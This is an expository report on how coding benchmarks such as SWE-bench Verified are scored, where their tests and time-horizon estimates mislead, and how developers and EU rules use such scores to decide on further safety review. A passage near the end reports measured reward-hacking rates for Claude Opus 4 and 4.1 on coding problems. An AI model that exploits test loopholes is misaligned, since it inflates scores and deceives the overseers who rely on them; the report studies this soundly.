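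When two models run the same benchmark, tasks that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. A paired test subtracts one model's result from the other's on each task, which cancels much of this variation in difficulty. Dan and colleagues used a paired test to compare Kimi K3 in two scaffolds, where it scored 96.0% and 97.7%. An unpaired interval would be about ±1.9 points, too wide to distinguish the two scores, but the paired test found a significant difference.

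Wang compared many pairs of models on Verified and found that, with one run per model, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. This gives an interval of about ±3.5 points. The 4.6-point gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro would then be clear if the setups matched, but the top three models would still be statistically tied.

Opus 4.6 trails Opus 4.5 by the equivalent of half a task and leads GPT-5.2 by four. With a single run of each model, a four-task lead can't be significant in a sign test, a simple paired test that counts only the tasks that one model solved and the other didn't. Even if there were only four such tasks and Opus 4.6 solved them all, chance would produce a result that one-sided one time in eight. To be significant, the lead would have to be at least six tasks, or 1.2 points.

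Averaging over many runs makes a paired test more sensitive, especially for closely related models. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point and calculated that averaging 36 results per task would shrink the error to about a quarter of its size. That would reduce ±3.5 points to about ±0.8, which would still leave the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 borderline. Models from different companies are also probably less alike than Wang's pair, which would make the test less sensitive. Readers can't run this test from the averages in the table because it requires the result for each task.

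All of this assumes the testers used the same setup. Anthropic recommends treating differences of less than 3 points with scepticism until the testers have documented and matched their setups.

### Best score or standard score

To rank models, testers should keep everything except the model the same. The standard setup doesn't have to produce any model's best score, as long as it lowers all the models' scores about equally.

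A safety assessment needs the highest score that the developer can honestly get. After release, users can change the prompt, build better scaffolds and pay for more attempts, so a low score from a poor setup is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. The 81.4% is therefore the better figure for a safety assessment of Opus 4.6. Part of the gain may be luck, since picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate ability, but overstating ability is the more cautious error here. Solutions copied from GitHub shouldn't count, because they don't show that the model can repair software.

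Anthropic partly follows this approach. For its safety assessment, it tested several versions of Opus 4.6 from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and took the highest score. On one internal AI research task, an experimental scaffold produced more than double the standard scaffold's score.

Developers can't assume that such gains will shrink as models improve. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. On the harder questions, the most capable Claude model in the test gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, and its score varied by up to 28 points, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. GAIA's tasks differ from software repair, where Dan and colleagues found that the two stronger models depended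 less on the scaffold than the weakest one.

No one can prove that they have found the best possible setup, so a safety report should also describe how hard the developer looked for it. The two purposes require different information:

| | To rank models | To assess safety |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and prompt | The same for every model, with the full text | The best found, and what else the developer tried |
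| Effort and token limits | The same for every model, or a score at each level | The best level, and whether the score was still rising |
| Attempts | One per task, averaged over a stated number of runs | Also the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts |
| Selection | None, or the same method for every model | The best method found, and the number of attempts it chose from |
| Time and memory | The same limits for every model | How many failures the limits caused |
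| Internet access and project history | The same restrictions for every model | How the developer checked for copied solutions |
| Tasks | Benchmark version and a list of missing tasks | The same, with the score if the model had solved every missing task |
| Uncertainty | Paired differences with confidence intervals | The upper end of the confidence interval |

For Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic states the number of trials, the effort level, the sampling settings and the exact wording of the changed prompt. It doesn't name the scaffold or give the time and memory limits or the margin of error. For Terminal-Bench, it does name the scaffold and describe the hardware and limits. It also reports that GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% in Terminus-2, the scaffold used for Opus 4.6, and 64.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4%, so it leads by 7.9 points when both models use Terminus-2,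 but by only 0.7 points when GPT-5.2-Codex uses OpenAI's scaffold.

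## What a score says about real software work and autonomy

A well-run test shows how often a model completes the tasks in a particular set. Customers want to know whether the model can do an engineer's work, and safety reviewers want to know whether it could carry out long projects without help. How much either group can learn from a score depends on what the tasks contain.

### Mostly short repairs to familiar code

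The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified in 2024 estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the project. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that they expected 39% of the 500 tasks to take less than 15 minutes, 52% to take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 8% to take between one and four hours. They expected only three tasks to take longer. The average fix changes 5 lines in the shortest group, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour group.

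Nearly half of the tasks in Verified come from Django, compared with 37% in the original benchmark, and more than 80% come from the five largest projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. According to the classification Brand and Denain cite, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactoring.

The selection process excludes most other kinds of software work. Each task must come from a merged change that included its own tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and the reviewers then discarded issues whose goals were unclear. A model taking the test never has to design a system, ask a user what they meant, decide which of two requests matters more, review a colleague's code or maintain its own code a year later.

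The time estimates are also less precise than they look. METR had engineers fix six of the tasks. Four were estimated to take less than 15 minutes each, but they took the engineers 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are far too few to calculate a correction factor, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger difference of the same kind. On a small set of METR's own issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A "15-minute task" may therefore take a newcomer an hour or more. Like a newcomer, a model has no memory of working on the project, although Django's code probably appeared many times in its training data.

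### Scores from 2023 to late 2026

The best-known scores come from different setups. Claude 2 scored 1.96% on the original benchmark in October 2023. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified in August 2024, in a single run by OpenAI using a public scaffold called Agentless. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.84% in February 2026 was an average over many runs in Anthropic's setup. The tasks became fairer and the scaffolds better over this period, so the rise in scores probably exaggerates how much the models improved.

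Progress had slowed by then, apparently because many of the remaining tasks were faulty, but the scores then rose again. Anthropic's own figure for Claude Mythos 5, which was current in June, was 95.5%, according to a table in R&D World (2026). Vals AI tests models independently and runs nearly all of them in mini-SWE-agent. On 1 September 2026 its leader was Claude Opus 5 with 97.0%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark and no longer runs it on new models because scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between models, which researchers call saturation.

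Vals AI also sorts its results by the reviewers' time estimates. These five models all ran in mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | Under 15 min (194 tasks) | 15 min to 1 h (261) | 1 to 4 h (42) | Over 4 h (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 65% | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88% | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 88% | 74% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% | 100% |

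The estimated length of a task used to predict fairly well whether a model would solve it, but for the best models it now predicts almost nothing. GPT-5, from August 2025, did much worse on the longer tasks. A year later, DeepSeek's model solved all 45 tasks estimated to take more than an hour, and its average cost across the benchmark was about ten cents per task.

It is hard to say how much of this last rise comes from better engineering, because a model scoring 97.0% must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged faulty.

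On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score depends heavily on who ran the test. In June, Anthropic reported 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to R&D World. Scale AI's own leaderboard uses one scaffold for all models. Its top entry on 14 September was Muse Spark 1.1 with 61.5%, according to Morph, a software vendor. But the leaderboard had no results for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, so 61.5% is a poor guide to what the strongest models could do. On the version of Pro that Dan and colleagues repaired, the best scores are already above 95%.

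Developers have started to quote newer benchmarks. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it compared the model with Claude Opus 5.5 on FrontierSWE v2, according to Online Tech Tips' *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Scores on other new tests are much lower than on Verified. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, published the same day, Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%. Every model ran on the same platform and could earn partial credit. The median request is 148 words long, but the median reference solution changes 471 lines. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

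Partial credit can make work look more finished than it is. Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities built a test of 273 tasks from real users' requests, with an average of eight or nine hidden requirements per task. According to Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026), an Arabic news report, GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the requirements on average but met all of them in only 26.4% of the tasks. It completed 17.9% of the tasks that required changes throughout a repository.

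These scores are low partly because both teams looked for hard tasks. The Alibaba team used sessions in which people had struggled with an AI tool, for example by rewording a request several times or undoing the tool's changes by hand. A model could fail most of these tasks and still handle most of a normal day's requests.

Tests on companies' private code partly avoid this kind of selection, but their results differ. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes 65 tasks from the data company's own merged pull requests, nearly all from a codebase with 17 million lines of code excluding tests. In the best scaffold Snowflake tried, Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three attempts. Changes that involved both Java and C++ passed in 55% of attempts, compared with 80% for Java alone. In Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), the best result on private code from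 several companies was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Snowflake counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, and it kept only tasks with enough good tests, which probably removed the vaguer work. Specific Labs used only ten tasks. Its 640 attempts were divided among eight combinations of model and scaffold, which works out to 80 attempts per combination, or eight per task. The 38.8% score is therefore 31 successes out of 80, and two or three unusual tasks could have changed it a great deal. Snowflake also sells a coding agent, which it tested on the same tasks.

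### Whether maintainers would accept the work

Passing the tests is a lower standard than real projects apply, since a maintainer also has to be willing to accept the code. To measure the difference, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

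METR added 47 of the original human patches to check how consistent the maintainers were. All 47 had originally been merged, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score. They would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so its size depends heavily on which project's standards apply. The study did not include Django, the benchmark's largest source of tasks.

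Maintainers rejected some patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, or didn't fix the problem even though they had passed the tests. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude Opus 4 scored much higher on the benchmark than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many of its patches passed tests that the older model's had failed, and were rejected only for code quality.

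Some of the study's conditions put the models at a disadvantage. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise the patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the rejected patches. Other conditions helped the models, since METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests and told them the patches had passed an automatic check. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the benchmark's tests. When maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue. That sample wasn't random, though, and OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair rejections are more common. If the tests reject good patches more often than METR assumed, the true gap is smaller than METR's estimate.

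Customers can take METR's result more or less at face value and expect that a patch that passes will often need more work before anyone can use it. The result is weaker evidence for a safety assessment, because it shows what the models did by default, not what they could have done after a few rounds of feedback. It also predates the models that score above 90%. METR found some sign that the acceptance rate was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was only 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not evidence of a slower rise.

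METR connected the gap with its earlier 2025 study, in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI tools, although the best models of the time could resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. The slowdown is less surprising if half of the passing patches need repair and someone has to read all of them to find out which. Those tools are now well over a year old, so the study can't show whether today's models would still slow the same developers down.

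### Measuring ability in human hours

A resolve rate has no natural unit, and it stops being useful when models reach the top of the scale. Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a different measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of succeeding.

To calculate it, they collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. Each model then attempted every task about eight times. Finally they fitted a curve to each model's results:

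*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure estimates *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. *β* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Because the curve is symmetric, a model whose 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon should succeed only 20% of the time on tasks five times longer than the 50% horizon.

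From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes.

Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation on SWE-bench Verified, using the reviewers' time estimates for *t*. Growth was again exponential, but the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models from the same period on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the reviewers' estimates explain the difference. Those estimates were especially low for the easiest tasks, compared with the times of METR's contractors, and weak models solve mainly easy tasks. Suppose an early model has a horizon of 5 minutes by the reviewers' estimates but 20 minutes by the contractors' times, while a later model has a horizon of 60 minutes by both. The horizon then grows twelvefold by the reviewers' estimates but only threefold by the contractors' times, so the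 reviewers' estimates produce a doubling time less than half as long. Contamination may also have steepened the curve, if newer models had seen more of the answers.

METR used the maintainer study to recalculate horizons on Verified, counting a task as solved only if a maintainer would accept the patch. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes by the tests and 2 minutes by the maintainers' standard, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's own tasks. The 2-minute figure is particularly rough because few Verified tasks are that short, so the curve extends beyond most of the data. Still, one model's horizons can differ by a factor of almost 70 depending on the tasks, the people who set the human times and the standard for success, so a horizon means little without these details.

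The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take a person, though people tend to read them as how long the model can work alone. The model usually finishes much faster. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't do every task that takes a person two hours. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's contractors knew little about the code beforehand, so the horizon reflects how long the work would take a new hire, and someone who knew the project would be quicker.

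The measure now has the same problem as the benchmarks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and it has too few. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or longer. Human completion times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured. Even before the enlargement, the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main developers wrote in a note for METR (2026), "I really have no idea" whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

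With so few failures to work from, the estimated horizon starts to depend largely on statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and older models' by less. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. On Verified, the method would no longer work for the best models. DeepSeek V4 Pro does at least as well on the long tasks as on the short ones, so there is no falling curve to fit.

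### From fixing issues to automating research

Developers watch coding scores partly as an early warning that AI could automate AI research. Some evidence supports this use. METR's tasks include seven in machine-learning research, each set at eight hours. Across the whole collection, the best models' horizons have grown at a fairly steady rate for years. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth to greater reliability, better reasoning and tool use, and more skill at recovering from mistakes, all of which a researcher also needs. They also scored their longer tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate.

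If other abilities follow the same path as coding but later, a coding score gives early warning of them. METR found that time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. At one doubling every seven months, screen-based computer use would take about three to four years to reach the software horizon measured at the same time. However, no one has measured the corresponding gap between repairing code and directing a research programme, which limits how useful a coding score is as a warning.

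Models might also improve quickly at coding without a matching improvement in research. According to the METR note, any task that a computer can grade can also become training material, and coding supplies enormous numbers of them. No automatic test can determine whether a model picked a worthwhile question or whether a surprising result is real. Kwa and colleagues noticed that models struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given, and much of research is like that. METR's tasks are also self-contained, and none involves the repeated discussion with people that most months-long projects depend on.

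Unsupervised work also requires far more reliability than a 50% horizon measures. A model that succeeds on 97% of repairs would complete 20 in a row without a mistake only about 54% of the time, assuming that its errors were independent and nobody corrected them. A model may catch some of its own errors, but the maintainers' reviews show that tests miss others. METR says that some kinds of work would be worth automating only at a success rate of at least 98%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, and neither Verified nor Pro comes close to that standard.

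Even perfect coding might speed up research less than one would expect. If writing and debugging code takes half of a project's time and a model reduces that to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. A fivefold speed-up, the pace in OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, would require removing 80% of the total time, including some of the time spent choosing experiments, interpreting them and waiting for them to run. This calculation assumes that the project stays the same, but faster coding might also let researchers try many ideas they would otherwise have skipped, which could increase the effect.

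Time horizons don't translate directly into research speed. According to the METR note, doubling a model's horizon does not double how much work it automates, because a model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to resolve. Calculating the speed-up would require records of how long researchers spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves, on tasks of many lengths. Coding tool logs or screen recordings could supply this data. AI companies can collect it from their own staff, but outsiders usually can't.

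## Deciding which scores call for further safety review

A full safety assessment tests whether a model could raise risks to public safety, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a frontier capability assessment. It can include trials with human participants, sessions in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and tests by outside partners. A coding benchmark is cheaper. Running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified cost roughly $50 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about ten cents a task.

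Developers can use a cheap benchmark to make two decisions. In screening, they decide whether a new model differs enough from the last fully assessed one to need its own full assessment. In a threshold check, which is part of a full assessment, they decide whether the model is below a capability threshold. Screening only requires an accurate difference between the two models' scores, but a threshold check requires an accurate score because it compares one model with a fixed level.

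### How errors affect each decision

A threshold check often relies on a rule-out evaluation, in which a low score can end the review but a high score only means that it continues. Reviewers therefore look again at a score that an error has raised, but they may miss an error that lowered it.

Suppose that a score of *T* triggers further review, and that the tests reject a share *r* of correct solutions and accept a share *a* of wrong ones. The formula for grading errors then gives the share of tasks, *p*, that a model must truly solve before it triggers the review:

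*p* = (*T* − *a*) / (1 − *r* − *a*)

Suppose a score of 50% triggers a review. If the tests reject 20% of correct work and accept no wrong work, a model can correctly solve up to 62% of the tasks without triggering the review. If they accept 20% of wrong work and reject no correct work, a model that correctly solves only 37.5% of the tasks will trigger it, earlier than the developer intended. If the trigger is 80% and the tests reject 25% of correct work, even a perfect model would score 75%, so no model would ever trigger the review.

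Contamination, like lenient tests, can inflate the score that is checked against a threshold. OpenAI said it audited SWE-Bench Pro partly because flawed evaluations can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to deploy.

When screening compares a new model with an old one, tests that accept wrong work no longer err towards caution. If tests reject a share *r* of correct work and accept a share *a* of wrong work, and these rates are the same for both models, the observed gain is the true gain multiplied by (1 − *r* − *a*). Strict and lenient tests therefore both shrink the observed gain. Contamination can exaggerate a gain or hide it. If the old model was trained on many of the answers, for example, its inflated score hides a real improvement in the new model. Saturation can also hide a real improvement.

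| Fault | Threshold check | Screening | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct work | A capable model may look safe | Part of the gain disappears | The developer undersells the model |
| Tests accept wrong work | The developer may review a model unnecessarily | Part of the gain disappears | The developer oversells the model |
| Contamination | The developer may review a model unnecessarily | The gain looks too large or too small, depending on which model saw more answers | The developer oversells the model |

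### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic had to make a screening decision in August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1 about three months after Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) lists two ways for a model to qualify:

- It does notably better on automated tests in areas that matter for risk, by an amount equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. (Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods.)
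- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities have accumulated.

Anthropic compares a new model with the last one it fully assessed, which may not be the last one it released. Without this rule, a developer could release a series of small upgrades, compare each with the one before and never reach the limit. The six-month rule covers improvements that the automated tests might miss, such as those from better fine-tuning.

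Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 met neither condition. It gave no estimate of the model's effective compute and didn't explain how it would derive one from test results, so outsiders can check the dates but not the judgement about capability.

The policy required no further tests, but Anthropic ran some automated ones anyway to track progress and check its assumptions. These are the main coding, AI research and cybersecurity results:

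| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Threshold, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SWE-bench Verified problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 | 21 |
| Speeding up low-level code (best result) | 72.65× | 58.47× | – |
| Speeding up language-model training (average of best results) | 2.993× | 2.837× | 4× |
| Training a model on text-based tasks (best score) | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Forecasting error (best result, lower is better) | 6.15 | 6.541 | – |
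| Writing a compiler: basic tests passed | 64.44% | 74.4% | – |
| Writing a compiler: advanced tests passed | 9.44% | 6.81% | – |
| Cybench security challenges solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 | none |

These results fit Anthropic's description of Opus 4.1 as an incremental update. The model did slightly better on software repair and slightly worse on most of the research tasks. But several research scores are the best result from a set of attempts, which depends heavily on luck. The lower scores are therefore weak evidence that the model had become worse at research.

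When assessing Opus 4.1, Anthropic skipped trials with human participants, expert testing, its second suite of AI research tasks, a survey of how its staff used the model, and new tests by government partners. It also gave low priority to tests that models had already saturated, because these no longer provided useful information. That makes sense for measuring change, but it weakens one of the main findings. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 stayed below the critical thresholds on every unsaturated autonomy test, which leaves out the tests most likely to show a high score.

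The SWE-bench result was also closer to its threshold than the word "incremental" suggests. Opus 4 had fallen 4.4 problems short and Opus 4.1 fell 2.6 short, so a minor update had closed about 40% of the gap. If the hidden tests had wrongly rejected all of Opus 4.1's correct solutions to three of the 42 problems, the model's true result would have been above the threshold. This is quite possible, because OpenAI later found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

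Anthropic released Opus 4.1 under the same safeguards as Opus 4, the stricter of the two sets it had considered for Opus 4. A wrong decision about whether Opus 4.1 needed further safety review could therefore have mattered only if the model had needed even stronger safeguards.

### Microsoft's first screen

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety frameworks, some of which include a formal screening step. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) calls this step a leading indicator assessment. The assessment uses benchmarks for six general abilities: advanced software engineering; autonomy, planning and tool use; general reasoning; scientific and mathematical reasoning; long-context reasoning; and spatial understanding.

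Microsoft screens every model that falls under the rules for advanced models in the EU, California or New York. It also screens models that it has fine-tuned with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. It runs the screening benchmarks during and after the main phase of training, after fine-tuning, before deployment, and then at least every six months. Any model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment. Microsoft's framework doesn't define that phrase with a score or name any coding benchmark.

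Microsoft does set one numerical threshold, for choosing benchmarks. The best models should typically score below 70%, so that better models have room to stand out. SWE-bench Verified, with a top score of 97.0%, clearly fails this condition. SWE-Bench Pro fails it by Anthropic's figure of 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5 but meets it by Scale AI's leaderboard, where the top score in mid-September was 61.5%. Microsoft doesn't specify whose figures to use.

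The 70% limit protects against saturation but not against faulty tests, and it may even favour benchmarks that have them. If a benchmark's tests reject 35% of correct solutions, scores cannot exceed 65% however good the models become. The benchmark will look unsaturated, and a developer that relies on it will miss real improvements. Microsoft also requires enough test questions to allow for random variation in a model's answers, but this does not correct errors that always lower the score.

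In the deeper assessment, Microsoft describes four levels of autonomy, partly in terms of software work:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour |
| Medium | Software tasks that take a person a few hours, but with human help when complex errors arise |
| High | A range of general tasks that take a person several days, or the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level |
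| Critical | The whole process of AI research and development, at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

Models rated low or medium can go ahead under Microsoft's ordinary rules, while those rated high or critical need further review and stronger protections. A model can reach the high level through coding ability alone, so coding benchmarks are directly relevant to the decision. But the high level refers to "the vast majority of coding tasks", which covers far more than the short bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified, so a score of 97% there wouldn't show that a model had reached it. Microsoft calls its thresholds qualitative and says this gives it flexibility while the science is still developing, but it also means that two careful reviewers could place the same model at different levels.

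When Microsoft documents a model for customers, it may also rule out a high or critical rating by listing tasks that are essential for that rating and that the model "robustly fails to complete." To support this claim, its testers have to try hard to make the model succeed, for example by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or having several copies work together.

### Google DeepMind's screening

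Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions of the same model, the company compares the new version with the last one it assessed, looking at factors including the model's origin, size and performance on general benchmarks.

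A better score leads to a new assessment only if the company also believes that the improvement could seriously weaken its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. This is sensible in principle, since a model can improve at repairing web software without becoming more dangerous. But it makes the decision depend on judgement. The framework sets no numerical threshold comparable to Anthropic's fourfold increase in effective compute, and its sections on assessment and on AI research don't name a coding benchmark.

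The framework has two critical levels for AI research. A model reaches the lower one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher one if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. No benchmark run before release can settle whether a model has reached the lower level, because that depends on what happens once people use it. Google DeepMind therefore says it may combine tests of research ability with information about how fast its own research is going. It considers this adequate for AI research because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into such work than it does. It makes no such assumption for misuse, since attackers may try harder than the company's testers.

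Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, to give warning before a model reaches one. When a model passes an alert threshold, the company investigates. If it finds that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the alert threshold. This is a reasonable response to a false alarm, but contamination and lenient tests, which cause false alarms, could do lasting harm by repeatedly giving the company reasons to raise the threshold.

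The release of Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, under the previous version of the framework, shows how little of this process outsiders can see. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that the new model scored 68.5% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 56.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, the score rose from 31.1% to 77.1%.

Google DeepMind also ran the safety tests in its framework but published only a brief summary, as Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed several alert thresholds, all of which Gemini 3 Pro had already passed. It improved at AI research but was too inconsistent to reach the critical level. Readers can see how much its coding scores rose, but the summary doesn't show how much those scores affected the safety decision.

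### "Similarly safe" models in the EU

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced models, lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed.

A model with this status still has to go through a risk assessment before release, but the company can reuse any parts of earlier assessments that still apply. The company doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model or send the EU's AI Office the updated report normally required every six months for its most capable models. It also doesn't need independent external evaluators, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

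The Code's appendices, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, set three conditions, which apply separately to each kind of risk:

1. The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause harm, compared with an older "safe reference model".
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
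3. The company knows of no other difference in abilities, tendencies or protections that could materially increase the risk.

The reference model must have completed the full process, and the AI Office must have received a report on it, unless the model was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe, and gives the others similar protections, the largest can serve as the reference model for the other two.

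The Code doesn't name a coding benchmark or set a score, and its condition on scores is hard to apply. If a company compares a new model with an equally capable reference model on five independent benchmarks, the new model has about an even chance of scoring higher on each. It will therefore score at or below the reference model on all five only about 3% of the time. Without the allowance for error, an equally capable model would almost always fail the condition.

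But the Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty. Wang's work implies that, with one run of SWE-bench Verified per model, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 1.8 points. To be 95% sure that the new model is no better, the company would need it to score about 3 points lower or would need to run the benchmark many more times.

Opus 4.1 would have been a borderline case. Opus 4 came out before the Code, so it could have qualified as a reference model. But Opus 4.1 scored higher than Opus 4 on software repair and Cybench, so Anthropic would have had to argue that the gains were minor and did not materially affect risk. That argument would have been plausible, but it would have rested on Anthropic's judgement, as its actual screening decision did.

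The condition about other differences matters because a new version can behave differently without being more capable. Anthropic also tested Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole that satisfies the wording of a task without doing it properly. On a set of coding problems that encourage this, Opus 4.1 did so in 12% of cases and Opus 4 in 9%. Their overall rates across all the tests were the same, but Opus 4.1 did slightly worse on some, so Anthropic thought it might be somewhat more likely to reward hack in real use. A resolve rate would not reveal this, and a model that exploits loopholes in its tests might score higher. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, has proposed combining capability triggers with benchmarks that measure safety directly.

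The Code also requires companies to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose in advance, such as a set date or amount of training. These tests can be fully automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for a full assessment. If the results are worrying, the company must look more closely or repeat the full process. A coding benchmark could work well as one of these tests, since a company can run it often and would easily notice a sudden rise in the score.

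### Government evaluators

Governments also test models' coding ability, though often for purposes other than release decisions. In 2025, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation used SWE-bench Verified to compare models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models, all of which were already available.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no regulation to enforce, as the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter point out in a statement on the Future of Life Institute site. Its results can inform a developer's decision, but it can't use them to require a further review. The EU's AI Office does have a law to enforce, but the same experts warned in 2025 that it needed many more technical staff to do so, and recommended 100 people for its AI safety unit.

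## How Anthropic used a coding threshold

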